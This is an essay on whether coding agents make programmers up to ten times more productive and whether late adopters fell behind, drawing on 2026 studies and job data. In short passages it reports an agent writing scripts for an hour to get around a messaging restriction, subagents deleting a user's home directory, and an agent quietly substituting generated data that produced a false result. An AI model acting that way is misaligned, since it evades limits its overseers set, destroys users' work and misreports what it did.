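A self-report, a count and a trial can all be accurate and still produce very different figures for the same programmer. Suppose an agent lets a programmer write six times as much code, much of it for tests and small tools they would once have skipped, and finish their main tasks in 20% less time. A count of lines shows a sixfold gain, and a timed trial shows a gain of 1.25 times. If asked how much more valuable their work has become, the programmer may say "about twice", which nobody can disprove.

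These methods are also biased in different directions. Trials like METR's understate the gain because they lose the keenest users and the most suitable tasks. Counts overstate it when agents write long-winded code or employees try to raise their numbers. Asking people avoids both problems but relies on their judgement, which the 2025 trial showed can be poor.

Developers probably feel a larger gain than studies measure partly because agents save them effort. One developer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. In heavy traffic a taxi can take longer than walking, but the passenger arrives less tired and may remember the trip as quick. Similarly, handing a dull job to an agent could save a lot of effort without saving any time. People also have to guess how long the task would have taken by hand, and it is easy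 to guess too high.

The right discount for self-reports from 2026 is uncertain. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If the workers in METR's survey made the same error, correcting for it would lower their estimates from 1.6–2.1 to roughly 1.1–1.5. But nobody has shown that the error stayed the same as the tools improved, and METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

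### Who could come close to ten

None of these studies directly tests Karpathy's claim. He wrote that he *could* be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the tools, and an average over ordinary users can't rule that out for an expert. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are a better test because they already combine the tools skilfully. They had months of practice, expert colleagues and huge budgets, and by late 2026 they also had better models than the ones Karpathy was writing about. Code output at OpenAI rose close to tenfold, but the evidence on results suggests a gain of about two or three times. Setting up the tools better is unlikely to raise that gain to ten times, since experiments that changed only the harness raised success rates by a few percentage points.

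A roughly tenfold gain is much more plausible for someone working alone on new, self-contained programs. They don't wait for a colleague's review or a manager's decision, so coding and debugging may have taken up more than 90% of the project, as the formula requires. Karpathy's camera dashboard fits this description, and so do many programs researchers write to analyse a single dataset.

The gain is larger still if the person lacks the knowledge to do the job by hand. If a biologist would need three weeks to learn enough programming to build a small tool, and gets it from an agent in a day, the job goes about 15 times as fast. But the biologist spends most of the year on biology, so even that gain adds little to the year's output. Experienced programmers see a similar speedup when they work in an unfamiliar language.

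A tenfold gain is implausible for a programmer on a large commercial product while people still review each change and decide what to build. On some days an agent can do a week's work in an afternoon. To average a tenfold gain over a year, the programmer would need nearly every job to go that way, and the colleagues who review, test and approve the results would have to speed up almost as much. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer advising companies to find where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there. In many companies, that will be on work other than writing code.

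## Whether programmers who waited fell behind during 2026

Karpathy ended his post by telling programmers to roll up their sleeves "to not fall behind". He didn't argue for this advice, but it seems to need three premises:

1. Learning to use coding agents well takes a long time.
2. The skill stays useful as the models change.
3. Programmers without it lose work or influence.

If agents take only a weekend to learn, a programmer can wait until a job requires them. If the skill soon goes out of date, people who learn early lose most of their lead. And if employers don't care who has the skill, a programmer who waits may get less done but won't lose a career over it.

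The rate at which the skill goes out of date matters a great deal. Suppose a programmer learns *a* useful techniques a month, and known techniques stop being useful at a steady rate *δ*. After *t* months, the number that still work is

(*a*/*δ*)(1 − e^(−*δt*))

If *a* is ten techniques a month and half of what anyone knows goes out of date every six months, *δ* is about 0.116. Someone who started at the end of December 2025 would know about 43 techniques that still worked by the end of June. A colleague who started at the end of June would be 43 techniques behind, but the gap would shrink to 22 by December 2026 and 11 by the following June, even though both kept learning at the same speed. If nothing went out of date, the early starter would stay 60 techniques ahead for good, so the case for hurrying is strongest for skills that last.

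Programmers who waited also lost the extra work they could have done in the meantime. If agents make a programmer 1.5 times as productive, starting six months late loses the equivalent of three months' work. That loss happens once, whereas "falling behind" suggests a disadvantage that persists.

### How long agents take to learn

Little direct evidence exists on whether programmers who waited fell behind during 2026. Willison spent about a month experimenting before he used agents for real work, but he was already an expert programmer. The early Claude Code users in the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues gained less from months of practice than from a better model.

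Many people seem to have started late without much trouble. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports GitHub's October figure that agents contributed to one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. Some of the increase must come from early users opening more pull requests, and the figure doesn't measure how well newcomers used their agents.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites Anthropic's data from over four million conversations as evidence that experience helps people get better results from AI. Usage data can exaggerate this effect, because people who get poor results may give up. Those who remain after a year may have been well suited to the tools from the start.

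### Which techniques lasted

Willison counts three turning points between November 2025 and November 2026. The November 2025 models were followed by what he calls Fable-class models, starting with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. A user who can define a goal and provide the necessary tools can leave such a model to solve the problem by brute force. When he asked Fable 5 to help fix a display glitch in Safari, it built its own screenshot tool and a small server to record what was happening on the page. Three days after the release, the US government put the model under export controls, and users did not get it back until 1 July.

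The third turning point came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and game development. In August, Fable 5 had made Willison a raccoon heist game that looked like a game but played badly. In a talk on 25 September, he reassured programmers that designing a fun game still needed a person. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 three days earlier. When he later told that model to make his dull strategy game a lot more fun, it spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining. Willison follows the models closely and still picked a human skill that was already out of date, so other programmers can't expect to predict much better which skills will last.

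Willison's examples suggest several techniques that became unnecessary, though he doesn't list them. In December 2025 a programmer had good reason to divide a bug hunt into steps, build any special tool the agent needed, and correct it often. By late 2026 the strongest models could do much of this themselves.

People who build coding agents noticed the same change. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes one who had relied on backup mechanisms to make up for a weak model. When the model improved, those mechanisms became "shackles." Another said, "Today's design pattern may be tomorrow's anti-pattern." Removing the old mechanisms took work, so in this respect early builders were worse off than someone starting fresh.

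One of the builders expected managing context, compressing it and verifying results quickly to remain useful after the next release. Clear descriptions also still mattered. In Willison's experience, Fable 5.2, released in November, could build any software he could imagine and clearly describe. He used it to release three versions of his data tool Datasette and five of his command-line tool LLM in three weeks. But he had spent several years thinking about many of the problems it solved, so he had done much of the specifying before the model existed.

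Firm limits on agents probably became more important. Lyu and colleagues report that one agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another incident they report, thousands of subagents ran out of context, lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. A more persistent model is more likely to find the gap in a badly written permission rule. About four in five of the builders surveyed thought enforcing such rules outside the prompt was effective.

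The skills that lasted are mostly older than coding agents. In March Willison (2026) quoted the programmer David Abram, who said that the hardest parts of the job had always been understanding systems, debugging, designing architectures and making decisions, not typing code. Abram thought language models could solve none of these problems. He was too confident about debugging, as the Safari example shows, but his list is otherwise a fair guide to what a programmer still needed in late 2026. Someone who waited could practise all of it without an agent, by writing specifications and tests and reviewing colleagues' code. Early starters were therefore furthest ahead in their knowledge of settings and workarounds, which went out of date fastest.

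### What the job became

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 agent builders from 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 others. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees used coding agents directly in their daily work. Sixteen said they now implemented things faster, and none reported a slowdown. One interviewee hadn't written any code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines.

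Gathering requirements, coordinating with other teams and deploying software took about as much effort as before. "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was," said one interviewee. People noticed the other work more once coding took up less of their attention.

Agents also created new work, especially reviewing generated code and evaluating agents. Evaluation differs from ordinary testing because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose a team builds an agent that decides whether to refund customers, and tests it on 200 past requests for which the correct decisions are known. The agent gets 85% right, then 88% after somebody rewrites the prompt. Chance could easily produce a three-point difference with only 200 requests, so the team needs more requests or repeated runs to tell whether the new prompt is better, and both cost money.

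Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a reliable way to tell whether an agent's work was good. Teams often used a project's existing tests because they were available, even when the tests were outdated and rejected a better solution. One interviewee found that public benchmarks became useless within about three months because developers tuned their agents to them. Nobody had a good measure of taste, which another interviewee described as knowing where to make a change and what kind would be a good solution.

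The new work could reduce a programmer's influence or increase it. Some product managers built a working demo before writing any requirements, and some engineers took on work that used to belong to specialists. A programmer who couldn't produce a demo quickly may have had less say in what the team built. But people who could judge code well became more necessary. One interviewee said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that at that size colleagues had begun to give up reading them.

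Lyu and colleagues call the result "comprehension debt". A team takes on this debt when it accepts code that no one can yet explain or safely change, knowing that this will cause trouble later. At one interviewee's organisation, generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, or 45 times as much, and the interviewee could not work out what the extra lines were worth.

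These interviewees build the tools they were describing, which may make them optimistic, and 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies. Their jobs may show where programming is heading, but a programmer who maintains a hospital's booking system could have waited through 2026 without seeing most of these changes.

### What learners lose

Practicing with agents can also make it harder to learn programming itself. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly gave half an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

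Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

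More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. All were learning something new, and those without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
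|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the table doesn't prove that asking questions causes learning. More curious programmers may ask more questions and also remember more. Still, the programmers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI, and most people could copy their approach.

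The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, a much older model than those Karpathy was using. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more, because their users don't have to think as much about what to ask. But the quiz came immediately after a short task, and the researchers had told people to work as fast as possible. The result is good evidence that handing over a task can prevent someone from learning from it, but it doesn't show how much a programmer would know after a year of working with an agent.

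### Whether reliance on agents erodes expertise

The Trio experiment supports a broader worry that relying more on agents may make programmers worse at supervising them. Programmers need expertise to catch an agent's mistakes, and they build and maintain that expertise through practice, which they get less of if agents do the work that used to provide it.

In August, Willison (2026) quoted a scene from an essay by Florian Herrengt. A team is trying for the fourth time to fix a bug that even Fable can't solve. Someone asks the person who worked on the feature where the data comes from, and that person doesn't know and asks Claude. The two colleagues watch a long answer appear and can't tell whether it is true. The scene is an illustration rather than a documented case, but it resembles the comprehension debt that the agent builders described.

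An experiment outside programming found a similar pattern. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes people solving logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for AI did worse once it was gone. Some may have asked because they already found the puzzles hard, so the comparison may overstate the harm.

One reply is that the damage depends on whether AI replaces practice or adds to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This was not true of users who had qualified for two elite contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students and the ICPC for university students. This is probably because qualifying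 requires real skill, which selects for people who use AI to practise more rather than to replace practice. The quality of AI-assisted work therefore doesn't show whether a programmer is learning.

Some of the interviewed builders also replied that the profession has abandoned skills before without regret. One said that when compilers appeared, programmers distrusted them and wanted to check the machine code, but most eventually stopped writing it. Models are far less predictable than compilers, but a better model can still make some lost skills unnecessary, and a programmer who can no longer write a sorting routine from memory has probably lost little.

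It is less safe to assume that the next model will repair code nobody understands. Only 53.9% of the builders Lyu and colleagues surveyed rated handing maintenance back to AI as effective, the lowest figure for any practice in the study. 67.1% favoured keeping the specifications and tests so that an agent could rebuild the program from scratch, though that still requires somebody who knows what the program should do.

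*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* warns against treating the existing evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Usage records show how well people work with the tool, while experiments test what they can do without it, so people can do well on one measure and badly on the other. This distinction also affects who should hurry to adopt agents. Experienced programmers already have expertise to draw on and may slowly lose some of it, but beginners who start with agents may never acquire it, so they have more reason to spend time on the older layers of programming first.

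### Producing more than one can check

A programmer can also fall behind by using agents too much. In October, the AI researcher Jiralerspong (2026) told a story in *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)* that was very similar to something that had happened to him a few months before. A researcher begins by checking everything an agent does, finds that it is usually right, and checks less and less. He goes from running one experiment a day to two, then five, then ten. Eventually a result beats the baseline by 15%.

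A friend asks which dataset the researcher used, and the researcher doesn't know. The agent explains that it couldn't get the real data, so it generated 1,000 examples with simple rules. Only five of them are different. The impressive result is worthless, and so would be any later experiments that relied on it.

Jiralerspong calls this falling off "Slop Cliff", the point where actual productivity drops while perceived productivity keeps rising. This is one person's experience, retold for comic effect, though he says it is relatively common among people he has talked to. The mechanism is plausible. If checking an experiment takes 90 minutes, a researcher who does nothing else can check about five in an eight-hour day. At ten experiments a day, at least half go unchecked. If one result in five is wrong, about one undetected error enters the researcher's work every day.

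More practice with agents might have made this worse, because the researcher in the story stopped checking after the agent had been right many times. Karpathy's advice to work at the tools doesn't cover the skill of deciding how much output a programmer can responsibly use.

### Hiring and pay

The best evidence on whether programmers lost work in 2026 comes from payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data through June 2026 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It compares occupations where AI could do many of the tasks with those where it could do few.

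Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Base pay changed little, but it excludes bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income.

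Employment among software developers follows the same pattern by age. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows that it fell sharply for developers aged 22 to 25, fell modestly for the next-youngest groups and grew for older ones. Tech Times UK, citing another Stanford report, the AI Index, says employment among developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at reproducing knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what new graduates know. Experienced workers also have knowledge gained from practice, which is harder to replace. That would fit the interviews, in which agents could read a project's files but not the reasons its developers had never written down.

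But the data don't establish that AI caused the gap. It remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations and control for remote work and higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI became widespread. The tests that exclude computer occupations can't explain why young programmers in particular lost ground. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which would have hurt newcomers even without AI.

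The timing of the gap also counts against Karpathy's warning. By the same measure, the gap was already 15% in data through July 2025, months before Opus 4.5 and his post. It grew by only about four points, to 19%, in the following year. Slow adoption of the tools he listed can't explain a gap that mostly existed before those tools worked well.

Overall demand for programmers was recovering. Tech Times UK reports that US software job listings on the recruitment site Indeed rose by almost 15% from February 2025, while all listings fell by 7%. Software listings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Between May 2025 and May 2026, senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in software listings and roles with AI in the title for 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups. The AI roles are the best sign that employers wanted people who knew the new tools, but job titles don't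 show whether programmers with a year's practice had an advantage over those with two months'.

Other data also show no collapse. Lemire (2026) reports in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021 and that their average salary had risen slightly, to about $148,000. Those figures stop before 2026. In February Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's forecast that the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of the year. Employers were still advertising more software jobs in October, but "start to go away" is too vague for that to disprove the forecast.

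Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not significantly higher in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market, than in earlier summers. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. The finding doesn't contradict the payroll data, because the study covers graduates of every subject, and a computer science graduate who gives up on programming and takes a job in a shop doesn't count as unemployed.

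### The fall in computer science enrolment

Students were turning away from the field. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges. The centre will publish final figures in January.

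AI is a likely cause of the drop in enrollment, but not the only one. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI in technology fields, along with costs and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. Computer science enrollment had also just boomed. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive* (2026) reports that the University of Tennessee went from 291 undergraduates in the subject in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% to 555 in 2025, before most people had used an agent that worked reliably.

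Enrolment reflects what students expect, and they may be wrong. If many of them avoid the subject because entry-level jobs are scarce, fewer graduates will compete for those jobs in four years. A student who starts now won't look for work until about 2030, so they have little reason to rush to master the tools of December 2025.

### Early adopters compared with late ones

None of these employment or enrolment figures compares programmers who adopted agents early with those who waited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues group people by age and by how exposed their occupation is to AI, so two 24-year-old programmers are in the same group even if one used Claude Code from its release and the other refused to use it. The experienced developers whose employment grew also include both early adopters and people who waited.

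Individual accounts can't fill the gap, but one shows why the comparison would be hard to interpret. *Grieving the loss of details* (purplesyringa, 2026) describes a programmer's eight years of learning how computers work at the lowest level, including writing machine code by hand. After trying a language model on a pet project, the programmer swore not to use one for anything they cared about. Within a year, they went from having a planned future to worrying about applying for disability benefits.

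purplesyringa did not adopt the tools and felt shut out of the job market. By their own account, the trouble was that models had reduced the value of expertise in details, and working on code too large to keep in their head made them feel almost physically ill. Starting earlier would not have changed either. A study that found worse careers among late adopters would have to separate people who were late from people whose kind of work was disappearing.

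A study would also have to account for ambition, because programmers who try every new tool may be the ones who would have won promotion anyway. The fairest test would probably use companies that gave similar teams access to agents at different times for reasons unrelated to performance, such as when each office's software contract came up for renewal. Researchers could then compare the teams' pay and promotions a year after the last team got access. If the early teams were still ahead, Karpathy's warning would have solid support.
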